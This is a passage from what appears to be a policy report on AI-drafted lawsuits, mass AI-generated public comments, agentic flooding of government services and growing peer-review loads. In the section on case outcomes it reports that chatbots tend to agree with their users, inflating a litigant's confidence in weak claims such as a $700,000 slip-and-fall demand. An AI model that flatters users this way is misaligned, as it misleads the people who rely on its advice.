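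Lawyers are filing more too. Early entries rose by 23 percent in cases where both sides had lawyers. Shah and Levy suggest that lawyers also use AI to draft, and they worry that each side will keep filing more because the other does.

Even so, cases take no longer than before. The share of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days was about the same for those filed between 2023 and 2025 as between 2015 and 2019.

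Courts may be keeping up because they had spare capacity, or because many of the new entries are routine. AI may also make documents quicker to read. In *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026), Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, says she gets through AI-drafted motions faster than those that people write alone, which can be almost impossible to follow. More worryingly, judges may be giving each case less attention, as patent examiners did when they had fewer hours per application. The time a case takes cannot show whether this is happening.

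### Do AI-drafted complaints succeed?

Shah and Levy also compared how self-represented cases ended. Among those resolved within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 percent before AI and 63 percent afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 percent, and outright losses fell from 19 to 13 percent. Self-represented parties won fewer than 1 percent of these cases in both periods. The outcomes changed little, even though the number of cases had nearly doubled.

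Cohen-Sasson, in *The New Pro Se*, found almost the same rise in self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.3 to 16.9 percent, but less encouraging results for complaints that look AI-written. Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 complaints, mostly about civil rights and other federal statutes, on three features typical of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse and a varied vocabulary. After subtracting the rate of similar writing before ChatGPT, the study found signs of AI drafting in 13.9 percent of recent complaints, not counting those on court templates.

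Among recent complaints that did not use a template, those that scored as AI-like differed from the rest in several ways:

| | AI-like complaints | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Share from first-time filers | 79% | 70% |
| Dismissal rate | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Share ending at an early stage | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff's win rate, where a judgment favoured one side | 6.4% | 8.4% |

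The win rates are almost uninformative, because the AI-like group's rate is based on only 47 judgments, of which plaintiffs won three. The difference in dismissals is more reliable, but it covers only cases that have already ended, and weak cases tend to end first.

Cohen-Sasson's results are compatible with Shah and Levy's. AI-like complaints made up about 18 percent of the finished cases Cohen-Sasson compared. If judges dismiss them 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate should rise by only about 1.3 points, which would be easy to miss in national figures.

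The higher dismissal rate also does not show that AI harms a given plaintiff's chances. People with strong claims may be more likely to find a lawyer, while AI may lead people to bring weak claims they would once have abandoned. Cohen-Sasson suggests two other reasons for the higher rate. Chatbots are good at producing citations and legal phrases, but federal judges mainly look for specific facts that make a claim plausible. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so a person with a poor case may become more confident in it. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, told Kim about a plaintiff who had slipped in a shop and wanted $700,000, far more than the case was worth, apparently on ChatGPT's advice.

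### How many complaints did AI help to write?

Shah and Levy ran a random sample of 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026, through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged rose to 1 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. The sample included lawyers' complaints, and self-represented people were underrepresented in it.

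Stanford researchers have since shown that such estimates can vary widely. In the paper *Detection Objection*, they examined complaints from four state courts. Their November 2026 summary for Stanford HAI, *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, reports that among the complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, the share with signs of AI drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings.

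AI detectors struggle with legal writing because it has a narrow vocabulary and a lot of standard wording, and they may not have been trained on it. The Stanford team therefore started with filings that almost certainly involved AI because judges had found invented cases in them. The team then estimated how many new complaints resembled these filings more than they resembled complaints from before ChatGPT. This is a sensible method, but people who let invented cases through may use AI more carelessly than most, so their filings might be a poor guide to the complaints of someone who asked a chatbot for an outline and checked the result.

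The estimate of more than a third excludes debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). The local site Focal News reports that the share of complaints in Santa Clara that were AI-like rose from 19 percent in 2024 to 72 percent in 2026 among people representing themselves, and was about a third among lawyers.

The Stanford results suggest that Shah and Levy's figure of 18 percent may be too low, but not that it is too high. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human legal writing for AI. That check cannot show how much AI writing it missed, so the true share could be considerably higher. Neither study shows how many of these lawsuits were filed only because of AI, since people who were going to sue anyway may have used a chatbot to write the complaint.

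### Invented cases

Lawyers cite earlier cases to show that a court has already decided a similar question, but chatbots sometimes make these cases up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database of filings in which judges have found such AI-generated errors. He also described two subtler errors to Michigan Public (2025). Some filings attribute fake quotations to real cases. Others cite real cases that do not support the argument, which is harder to spot.

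By April 2026 Charlotin had counted more than 1,200 instances, about 800 of them from American courts, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). He had recently found ten in one day, each from a different court. The count is too low because it includes only errors that a judge noticed and wrote about.

Invented cases make citations less useful as a form of screening. Finding a relevant precedent used to take time and some skill, so a page of citations was modest evidence that the writer had done the research. Now such a page may mean more work for the judge, who has to look up each case, and similar work for the opposing side.

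Professionals make these errors too. A federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in penalties and costs over AI-generated errors. A lawyer for the insurer State Farm was fined $999.99 for citing cases that did not exist. According to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*, a fine one cent higher would have required a report to the California bar. Prosecutors and even judges have also put false citations into official documents.

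### How judges have responded

Fines are the courts' most visible response, but judges have also removed lawyers from cases. A federal judge did this to a California attorney who used fictitious citations in three filings in a Massachusetts insurance dispute. Fines reach few people without lawyers. TechRound counted at least 24 self-represented litigants whom courts had fined over AI use since the second half of 2023, compared with 41,490 self-represented cases filed in 2025 alone. Fines may make people check their citations, though they don't prevent long complaints that are accurate but hopeless.

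Some judges have banned individuals from filing. In November 2026 a Florida appeals court told the clerk to reject any further documents from a disbarred lawyer unless a lawyer in good standing had signed them. He had sent a trial court more than 70 documents since April 2025, many of them AI-generated. The judges wrote that "abusive AI filing poses a serious threat to the orderly administration of justice" (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*).

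A ban of this kind brings back a gatekeeper for one person. It is fair because the court acts only after that person has abused the system, but this also means it cannot reduce the general increase. In Cohen-Sasson's data, four out of five AI-like complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before.

In October 2026 Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal warned that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to people who rely on AI for irrelevant submissions. She was concerned about the growing number of long, aggressive and incomprehensible documents, some of which she suspected AI had written, though she did not point to any particular AI error in the case before her. She added that judges would not always have time to explain why an AI-generated argument was baseless. Mach (2026), in *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*,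 also quotes Vancouver lawyer Alex Mok, who says the province already had too few judges to hear every application and that AI is at most one cause of the delays.

Griffin's warning has a drawback. Part of a court's authority comes from giving reasons to the losing side. A person whose claim fails without an explanation may conclude that nobody read it and ask a chatbot to write an appeal.

Courts have been slower to use AI themselves. Shah and Levy say that current guidance bars federal judges from using it to draft opinions, but Braswell uses it to check documents. Clerks in Palm Beach County, Florida, began using software to sort and record electronic filings several years before ChatGPT, though this doesn't speed up judges' decisions. A group of current and former judges and academics published a guide to handling cases with AI in 2026, but policies remain patchy. Denning found in *Artificial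 Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts* that North Carolina's Supreme Court had no statewide rule and that only one of the state's trial court districts had issued its own.

The Los Angeles Superior Court and a Stanford team will soon test AI that flags errors in eviction cases and refers tenants without a lawyer to legal help, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026). If it works, it would improve the documents the court receives rather than reduce their number.

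Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges or to a new lower court that would sort them mostly with AI. That would add capacity, but people who cannot afford a lawyer would get a different kind of justice from people who can.

Others would make chatbot companies bear the cost. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped a woman reopen a settled case and submit a large number of frivolous filings. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a person and does not practise law. The case was still pending in June.

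### Unmet need or weak claims?

Before AI, many people had good reasons to sue but could not find or afford a lawyer. An estimated 75 percent of the 20 million civil cases in American state courts each year involve at least one party without a lawyer, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford Law's Rhode Center and Legal Design Lab Win Grant*. On this view, drafting effort was a bad filter that kept out people with sound claims, and the courts only seemed to be coping.

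Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organisations about suing four universities that had rejected his son, and none took the case. He wrote the complaints with AI and has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of them, according to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Amr Abouelmagd used ChatGPT to help write his filings in an international custody dispute and won an order from Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026).

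The settlement figures are better evidence than either story. Before AI, about 2,000 self-represented cases ended within 180 days each quarter, and roughly 390 of these settled. By the spring of 2025, more than 4,000 ended that quickly, and more than 900 settled. About 25% of the additional cases therefore settled, slightly more than the earlier 20%. If AI drafting had added mostly hopeless claims, as in the earlier screening example, we would expect a much lower share. However, some defendants may have paid small sums just to end a lawsuit, and the figures don't cover slower cases.

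The evidence on income is less clear. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who got their fees waived because they were poor fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent, so Cohen-Sasson doubts that the surge comes mainly from the poorest. But self-represented filings grew so much that the number with a waiver must still have risen by around 30 percent. People who earn too much for a waiver may still be unable to pay a lawyer several hundred dollars an hour.

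Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* goes further and doubts that AI caused the surge. It points to rising household debt and to the Trump administration's cuts to consumer protection and civil rights enforcement, which may have left people to sue for themselves. It also notes that self-represented filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and had risen by 42 percent between 2008 and 2012, during and after the financial crisis.

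The response is partly persuasive. In one of Shah and Levy's two datasets, the self-represented share rose from 12.5 percent in 2021 to 14.1 percent in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. But that rise only returned the share to its 2019 level, and by 2025 it had reached 19.9 percent. Weaker enforcement may explain part of the rise in 2025, but not the rise in 2024, because the administration took office in January 2025. Debt is a weaker explanation for federal courts, since people who fall behind on payments are usually defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. The response also wrongly describes the 1,600 sampled complaints as all coming from people without lawyers. AI probably caused much of the increase, but the Georgetown author is right that nobody has proved it or shown how much.

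Both readings could be partly true, and better data would help to separate them. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says the important question is whether AI brings lawsuits that would not otherwise exist. Researchers could ask a random sample of plaintiffs whether they used AI, looked for a lawyer, and would have sued without a chatbot. Experienced lawyers could also grade complaints from before and after 2022 without knowing the dates, which would measure merit more directly than dismissals do. To measure the burden on courts, researchers would need to know how many hours judges and clerks spend on each case, since a clear 20-page motion may take less time than two illegible pages. They would also need to follow cases through appeal, because a rise in reversals would suggest that judges were hurrying.

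State courts need this research most, because they hear more than 90 percent of American civil cases. Law360 Pulse's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that their civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mostly because of contract disputes. AI probably did not cause that rise, since Pangram flagged only 1 percent of federal complaints from 2023 as AI-written. Companies that sue over unpaid debts also file in bulk, so a later surge would not necessarily come from people without lawyers.

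### Has any court stopped functioning?

No American court appears to have stopped hearing cases because of AI, and Shah and Levy wrote in March 2026 that federal courts were "not yet visibly buckling". Vermont's federal court, which has only two permanent judgeships, received about 25 times its usual number of self-represented cases in 2024. Another 1,018 people filed there without a lawyer in 2025, which suggests that they still thought the court worth using. Most of these cases were simple, though, because an immigrant who sues over a delay usually has what they want once the agency makes a decision.

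The evidence fits poorly with the exposure prediction that institutions like courts should fail first. Courts' workload has grown, as the theory predicts, but cases still end on time and in much the same ways. The magazine Clarkesworld, which could turn writers away, had to close submissions within three months of ChatGPT's release.

It may be too early to judge. The share of new federal cases from self-represented plaintiffs had reached 22.3 percent by the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year, and Shah and Levy's data on case outcomes run only to December 2025. In the queue model, an office can seem fine until it is almost full, and nobody has measured how much spare capacity the courts have left. The escalation prediction has no support here so far, because these lawsuits have led to neither a riot nor a breakdown of government. The immigrants in Vermont were using a court for one of its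 purposes, getting an answer from a slow agency.

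## Legislatures and agencies facing mass comments and requests

People often conflate two problems facing legislatures and government agencies. These institutions may make rules too slowly to keep up with events, and they may struggle to hear the public because a single campaign can now send thousands of messages. Each problem can make the other worse. Consulting the public takes time, so a government in a hurry is tempted to skip it, especially if most of the replies look fake.

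### Are democracies too slow?

In *High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy*, the political scientist Kees van Kersbergen argues that when technology and society change quickly, a democracy can either bypass its normal procedures to act faster or keep them and solve problems too late. He expects either choice to add to public disappointment with democracy. He starts from Rosa's theory of acceleration but agrees with its critics that it lacks precise causes and measurements.

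CORDIS's *Slow-motion democracy in a fast-moving world* describes van Kersbergen's EU-funded plan to measure acceleration and study how eight democracies cope with it. The page describes planned research, not results, so the dilemma is still a hypothesis.

The speed of lawmaking certainly varies a lot, even within one parliament:

| Law | Formal proposal | Adoption | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
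| US Emergency Banking Act | 9 March 1933 | 9 March 1933 | same day |
| UK Coronavirus Act | 19 March 2020 | 25 March 2020 | 6 days |
| UK Online Safety Act | 17 March 2022 | 26 October 2023 | 19 months |
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 38 months |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | 25 January 2012 | 27 April 2016 | 51 months |

These are prominent laws, not a representative sample, so they cannot show whether lawmaking has become slower. They do suggest that its speed depends on more than procedure. The two British laws went through the same two chambers, but almost every member agreed in March 2020 that the government needed emergency powers, while online safety raised hard arguments about free speech and encryption. The time taken also depends on the starting date chosen. The online safety law took four and a half years if counted from April 2019,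 when the British government published its plans.

The EU's AI law can support either side. When the European Commission proposed it in 2021, the text had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and lawmakers added some. The proposal was out of date before it became law, as van Kersbergen would expect, but a faster legislature would have passed a law with a large gap in it. To test the dilemma properly, researchers would need to know how long hundreds of laws over several decades took to pass after each problem became visible, and they would need some way to judge whether the late ones did harm.

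There is some evidence that governments give up some openness to act quickly. Denmark's parliament makes important decisions quickly despite having many parties, according to Aarhus University Press's (2025) announcement of a book from a research programme that the parliament set up. Parties settle more matters in negotiated deals, and parliament delegates more powers. A concern raised in the book is that debate and information sharing may be moving into more closed settings.

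The European Commission has taken a similar shortcut. Since 2024 it has disregarded its own requirements for impact assessments and consultation in ten "omnibus" proposals, which amend several laws at once, according to GreenDeal-NET's commentary *Speed vs. Legitimacy in EU Policymaking*. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, found that the Commission had bypassed its guidelines when it revised major sustainability laws. The Commission hurried largely to reduce the burden on business, so this is weak evidence that faster technology forced it to take the shortcut.

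### Can a democracy choose its own tempo?

The political theorist Michael Saward doubts that fast change and weak government go together as closely as the acceleration theorists suppose. In *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'* (Saward, 2015), he points out that some of the hardest problems are slow, such as global warming and ageing populations. Governments can sometimes regulate fast-moving investment within their borders more easily than they can deal with either. He thinks little can be said in general about how well states cope, because it depends on the case.

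Politicians can also influence how fast politics seems to move. A mayor can tell the public that she is acting urgently while consulting widely in private, or appear calm while pushing through a quick decision. Saward treats this as a normal political skill, though a voter might reasonably call some of it deception.

His more practical suggestion is to build slowness into democratic procedures. A legislature can pause for public comment, run a pilot project before committing itself, or require a specialist committee to examine each bill. A country can hold a referendum in stages. Citizens' juries, small groups of ordinary people who hear evidence and deliberate, can consider particular proposals. Local governments and self-governing associations can take over some decisions from central government.

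Saward does not show that a democracy designed this way would cope better with fast change, and he accepts that the critics of acceleration are not entirely wrong. Designed delays also don't remove van Kersbergen's second risk, because a careful committee can still report after the damage has occurred. The two writers may disagree less than they seem to, since *Slow-Motion Democracy*, Aarhus University's web page for van Kersbergen's project, also says that slowness can be deliberate and valuable. They mainly disagree about how much choice governments have. The table of laws gives Saward some support, because parliaments can evidently act within days when their members agree.

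### Twenty thousand emails about gas appliances

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of the Los Angeles area, voted on two rules for gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have set sales targets for electric models but still allowed people to buy gas ones. Manufacturers, distributors and installers would have paid fees starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

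An item on the board's agenda usually attracts no more than five comments. This time the board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, which it rejected by seven votes to five.

Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not answer questions about who had paid for it.

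The evidence does not fully support the headline. CiviClick's website offers AI help with writing varied letters, but nobody outside the campaign has shown how the campaign used AI. The district did not definitively conclude that AI had written the emails, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

It is also unclear how many of the senders knew about their emails. The district's staff contacted about 175 of them and got five replies. Two confirmed sending a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. If the same proportion held for all 20,000 emails, 12,000 would be forged, but five replies are too few to support that estimate. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

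The other 170 people did not reply, which makes the range even wider. The share of the group's emails that were forged could be anywhere from under 2 percent, if all 170 really sent theirs, to 99 percent, if none did. People who learn that somebody used their name may be more likely to reply because they are angry, while invented senders cannot reply at all. The head of CiviClick says the company contacted more than half a million people in the region. About one in 25 of them would have had to take part, which is possible, but nobody outside the company has checked.

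The influence of the emails on the vote is the hardest part to establish. Insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly affected the decision. This is plausible, since two members changing sides would have reversed it. But the board had other reasons to hesitate:

- A federal appeals court had struck down the city of Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023.
- The US attorney for the area had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court.
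- Almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, according to Klink.
- About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of them worried about the cost of new equipment.

Interviews with the seven members who voted against the rules might show whether forged emails persuaded them, though few politicians would admit it. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026) reports a demand for an official investigation. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, has a stake in the findings, but an investigator could at least find out who paid for the campaign and whose names it used without permission.

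The emails did not overload the board, just as the telegrams about the World Court had not overloaded the Senate in 1935. They more likely made the effort of writing less useful for screening comments, since an email sent through such a platform is little evidence that a resident cared enough to write.

Even a small campaign can have an effect where comments are rare. In the San Francisco Bay Area, another air district was considering a rule to phase out gas water heaters. A software company that uses AI sent the district at least 85 letters on behalf of the Bay Area Council, a business group (Green 2026, *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*). The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the same quarter, though the council did not explain what the money was for. The district's staff recommended a year's delay, but supporters kept the rule moving, according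 to Sierra Club's *A Breath of Fresh Air. Bay Area Residents Win Again* (2026). The publicity about the letters may have helped them.

### Fake comments before generative AI

Campaigns could flood an agency with comments long before ChatGPT. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel 2021, Associated Press).

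The broadband industry's campaign group spent $4.2 million on more than 8.5 million fake comments about net neutrality in 2017, or about 49 cents each, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. A 19-year-old student submitted another 7.7 million, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*. He favoured keeping the net neutrality rules, so there were fake comments on both sides.

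The campaigns were clumsy. According to *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (Balla, Bull and colleagues, 2022), only about 6 percent of the comments were unique, and on nine occasions more than 75,000 arrived within the same second. A careful imitator today could avoid both clues by using a language model to word every comment differently and spreading the comments over weeks.

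The FCC repealed its net neutrality rules in December 2017 by three votes to two, along party lines. The public comments probably changed little, because the majority had already made its view clear. Federal agencies also have to consider the arguments and evidence in comments rather than count them as votes, so one sound technical objection should matter more than a million form letters.

This is partly why Balla and colleagues concluded that mass, automated and falsely attributed comments were not a crisis for American regulation. They knew of no evidence of widespread harm to particular rules. But they interviewed officials in 2020 and were writing about federal agencies. A local board is more exposed because its elected members have good reason to care how many residents object.

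### Complaints, claims and information requests

People also request government documents, apply for benefits, object to tax bills, and complain to regulators and ombudsmen. Officials usually have to deal with each of these individually, so the exposure prediction applies to them more directly than to public comments. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for the effects of AI across all of them in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*.

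They define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that AI agents cause and that substantially strains the service. Their definition of an agent includes an ordinary chatbot that can search the web. They used language models to search 13 areas of government in 12 countries, including Brazil, Estonia, Japan and the United States, which gave them 2,288 services to consider. A service entered the dataset only if it met three conditions:

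1. There was a plausible way for AI to make submissions cheaper.
2. There was evidence that demand had changed.
3. A government source or a reputable outside one blamed AI for the change.

Only 84 cases passed, fewer than one in 25. They came from 11 countries. Legal services supplied 19 of them, complaints to regulators 10, and benefits 9. Schmitz and colleagues counted 76 cases of qualitative flooding and 50 of quantitative flooding, which overlap as follows:

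| Change in submissions | Cases |
|---|---|
| Longer or more complex, but not more numerous | 34 |
| More numerous, but not longer or more complex | 8 |
| Both | 42 |

In 87 percent of the cases, AI helped people produce sophisticated text with little effort, and they did the rest by hand. Most acted in good faith, but some did not, such as Brazilians who applied for disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates. A few organised campaigns sent large numbers of information requests or challenged large numbers of Americans' voter registrations.

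Information requests can easily overload agencies because making a request takes far less work than answering it. A person can write one sentence asking for every email on a subject, and an official then has to find the emails, read them and remove private details. Australia abolished its application fee in 2010, but its government has considered reintroducing a fee because of a wave of requests that it attributes to AI. Opposition politicians called the plans undemocratic.

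Long complaints cause a similar difficulty for an ombudsman, because somebody has to read a 40-page complaint to find out whether it contains any more than a two-page one. As with lawsuits, some of the additional complaints will be justified. Easier access increased demand before chatbots too. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33 percent.

The dataset's main weakness is that its definition requires AI to have caused the surge, but a case could be included if somebody credible said that it had. Government officials said so in 58 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26. An understaffed agency may find it convenient to blame AI. Schmitz and colleagues reply that so many officials in so many countries are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. This is a fair argument that AI is having some effect, though officials read the same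 news stories, so their judgments are not fully independent.

Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Only 25 of the cases have figures for the number of requests over time, and some of the surges they chart began before ChatGPT. They did not measure what share of services AI has not affected, so the 84 cases cannot show how common flooding is. They wrote all their prompts in English, so they may have missed cases outside the English-speaking world. Officials can also recognise AI prose more easily in a long letter than in a short online form, which may be why longer submissions dominate the sample.

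So far the strain is moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and requests for more money, but no service that had collapsed. In the more serious cases, such as Dutch objections to property tax valuations, a successful submission is worth money or obliges officials to act, and the effort of preparing one used to be the main limit on how many were submitted. These features fit the screening account better than the idea that information now moves too fast.

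### Fees, identity checks and reading software

Governments took some explicit action in 56 percent of the cases. They introduced AI tools in 21, added friction in 14 and made small changes to the design of the service in 13. Schmitz and colleagues did not measure whether these measures worked, so the comparison below relies mostly on earlier surges and on reasoning about incentives:

| Remedy | What it can reduce | What gets past it | Who bears most of the cost |
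|---|---|---|---|
| Fees and limits | Large numbers of cheap requests | Long requests, and campaigns with money | People on low incomes |
| Digital identity | Stolen names and repeat requests | Long requests from real people | Taxpayers, and people without identity documents |
| AI-assisted reading | Time spent on duplicates and length | Points that the software misreads | Taxpayers, and people with unusual cases |
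| Checks that a human submitted | Fully automated sending | People who paste in AI text | Agencies, and people whom the check wrongly rejects |

Fees are a particularly poor way to limit comment campaigns. A charge of $1 per comment would have cost the South Coast campaign about $20,000, which a business group could easily afford, but it would have deterred some residents from commenting. The same charge would have tripled the cost of the broadband industry's 2017 campaign, so fees deter campaigns of millions of comments more than campaigns of thousands. Many countries prohibit fees for benefit applications.

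Friction can be targeted more precisely than this. Japanese officials blocked certain internet addresses from submitting to a consultation on energy policy. The Dutch government stopped middleman firms from collecting fees on certain kinds of valuation objection, which put the cost on the firms rather than on homeowners. But some forms of friction no longer work reliably, such as the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots.

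Digital identity would have answered the question that the five replies in Los Angeles left open. If senders had to log in with a verified account, it would be hard to use someone else's name without permission, and an agency could limit each person to one comment. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, and in South Korea it is compulsory. South Korea still appears in the dataset, because its electronic filings for payment orders became more complex. This is to be expected, since a real person can log in and submit a very long document.

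American local agencies have no such system. Planning experts have suggested asking commenters for a ZIP code, but a company with a database of half a million residents probably knows their ZIP codes already. Stronger checks may put off people who fear a data leak or retaliation from an employer. Agencies could partly address this by verifying people first and then letting them comment anonymously.

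Software that groups comments by argument would instead reduce the incentive to send mass comments. If 20,000 emails contain a dozen distinct points and officials see only those points, another 10,000 emails repeating them gain the campaign nothing. The software would also reduce the time officials spend reading long complaints. However, it might drop the one unusual comment that identifies a real flaw, and many countries restrict automated decisions. It also cannot show an elected board how many residents care.

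To measure public opinion, a board would do better to survey a random sample. A survey of 1,000 residents would be accurate to within about three percentage points, and no campaign could add names to it. Saward's citizens' juries have the same protection if the organisers choose the members by lot. These methods cost public money and take time, but their results don't depend on how many comments people submit.

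Redesigning a whole service, for example with structured forms and automatic payments to people who qualify, can help both honest applicants and officials, but it can take years and often needs new legislation. Schmitz and colleagues therefore expect governments to respond to a surge by adding friction, which makes services harder for the public to use, because nothing else will be ready in time. They recommend that governments check now which services are exposed, plan identity systems for them, and find out which measures are legal.

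### The American bill on mass comments

Congress is considering a narrower remedy, the Comment Integrity and Management Act, from the Louisiana Republican Clay Higgins. The bill would require federal agencies to check "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment. It would also require them to label mass comments and publish a policy on computer-generated ones.

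The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) originally let an agency post one copy of a mass comment with a count of the others. The committee chair's replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), dropped this option. Posting a single copy would have saved some work and made the public record easier to read, but it would have hidden small differences between comments.

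Both versions would do little about the problems in Los Angeles. They apply only to federal rulemaking. Checking that a human submitted a comment does not show that the person used their own name or wrote the comment. The label covers organised submissions that are identical "or substantively identical", which leaves agencies to decide how different two AI-written letters must be to avoid the label. Neither version gives agencies any money for the work.

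In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Higgins says he changed the bill to meet the minority's concerns and that "no one should oppose" it. The committee approved it by 24 votes to 19 in July 2026, the latest step listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). According to Legis1, the vote split entirely along party lines, with Republicans in favour.

California state senator Christopher Cabaldon proposed a blunter rule in February 2026 that would let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments. Agencies would first have to identify these comments, and AI detectors struggle even with legal complaints. The rule could also let agencies ignore a resident who holds a strong view and used a chatbot to express it clearly.

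### Is there a link to unrest?

The campaigns in California led to press conferences and calls for an investigation, but no riots. Schmitz and colleagues recorded the observed effects of each case where they could and report no unrest. They were not looking for unrest specifically, but a riot over a benefits office or a planning consultation would have been hard to miss. They also think an outright operational collapse is unlikely.

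Fees or long waits could also contribute to instability more slowly, by lowering trust in government. Schmitz and colleagues cite research linking poor experiences of public services to lower trust. But this report's definition of social instability requires more than a fall in trust.

The mass challenges to voter registrations probably come closest to a real danger, because they affect who can vote rather than how long people wait for an answer. If officials could not clear the challenges before polling day, or removed eligible voters by mistake, the losing side would have a reason to reject the result. The dataset includes such challenges as a case of flooding but does not record any violence resulting from them.

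## Universities and peer review as papers multiply

Before publishing a paper, scientific journals and conferences ask other researchers in the field to judge it, a process called peer review. These reviewers are mostly volunteers, whereas courts and government agencies pay people to read what the public sends them.

*Organization Science*, a leading management journal, reviews submissions in stages. A managing editor checks each new paper for plagiarism and other obvious problems. A deputy editor then decides whether it deserves a closer look, and a senior editor who knows the subject either rejects it or sends it to reviewers. The reviewers write reports and recommend a decision, but the editor makes it. A rejection before outside review is called a desk rejection. In computer science, conferences matter as much as journals. Conference reviewers score papers on a fixed schedule, the authors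 reply, and senior researchers choose which papers to accept.

Peer review in its current form is much younger than the learned journals that followed printing, and *Nature* did not require it for every article until 1973. Researchers review without pay partly because others do the same for them, and partly because it gives them a say in what counts as sound science. Lovén (2026), in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, describes peer review as a way to ration expert attention, since a few qualified people read a paper before everyone else spends time on it.

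By early November 2026, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, had collected 125,048 reviews from volunteers for its 2027 meeting. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) assumes three hours for each review, which comes to about 188 years of full-time work.

Editors saved some of this time by judging the writing. They took fluent prose and citations to the right earlier work as signs that the author had put in effort and knew the field. These signs were weak evidence that the results were correct, and relying on them disadvantaged good researchers writing in a second language, but an editor could check them in minutes. Chatbots can now write just as fluently, so peer review has lost part of its ability to screen out papers that took little effort.

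### Growth before ChatGPT

Submissions were already rising quickly before generative AI. ICLR received 489 papers in 2017, according to *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). The conference reviewed 4,833 for its 2023 meeting, whose deadline was two months before ChatGPT came out. Naito notes that across science, the number of articles had been growing faster than the number of active researchers.

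Reviewers were also getting harder to find. *Tenure Under Pressure* (Jiang, 2025) cites surveys in which researchers declined more than half of their invitations to review. Reviewers' verdicts were also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, another AI conference, sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026).

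*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Samsun Knight's estimate that ICLR submissions grew by 25 percent a year before ChatGPT and 59 percent a year afterwards. By November 2026 reviewers had scored 40,458 papers for the 2027 meeting, more than twice as many as the year before. AI probably explains part of this growth, but the field has also attracted many more researchers, and nobody has separated the two effects.

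### What changed at *Organization Science*

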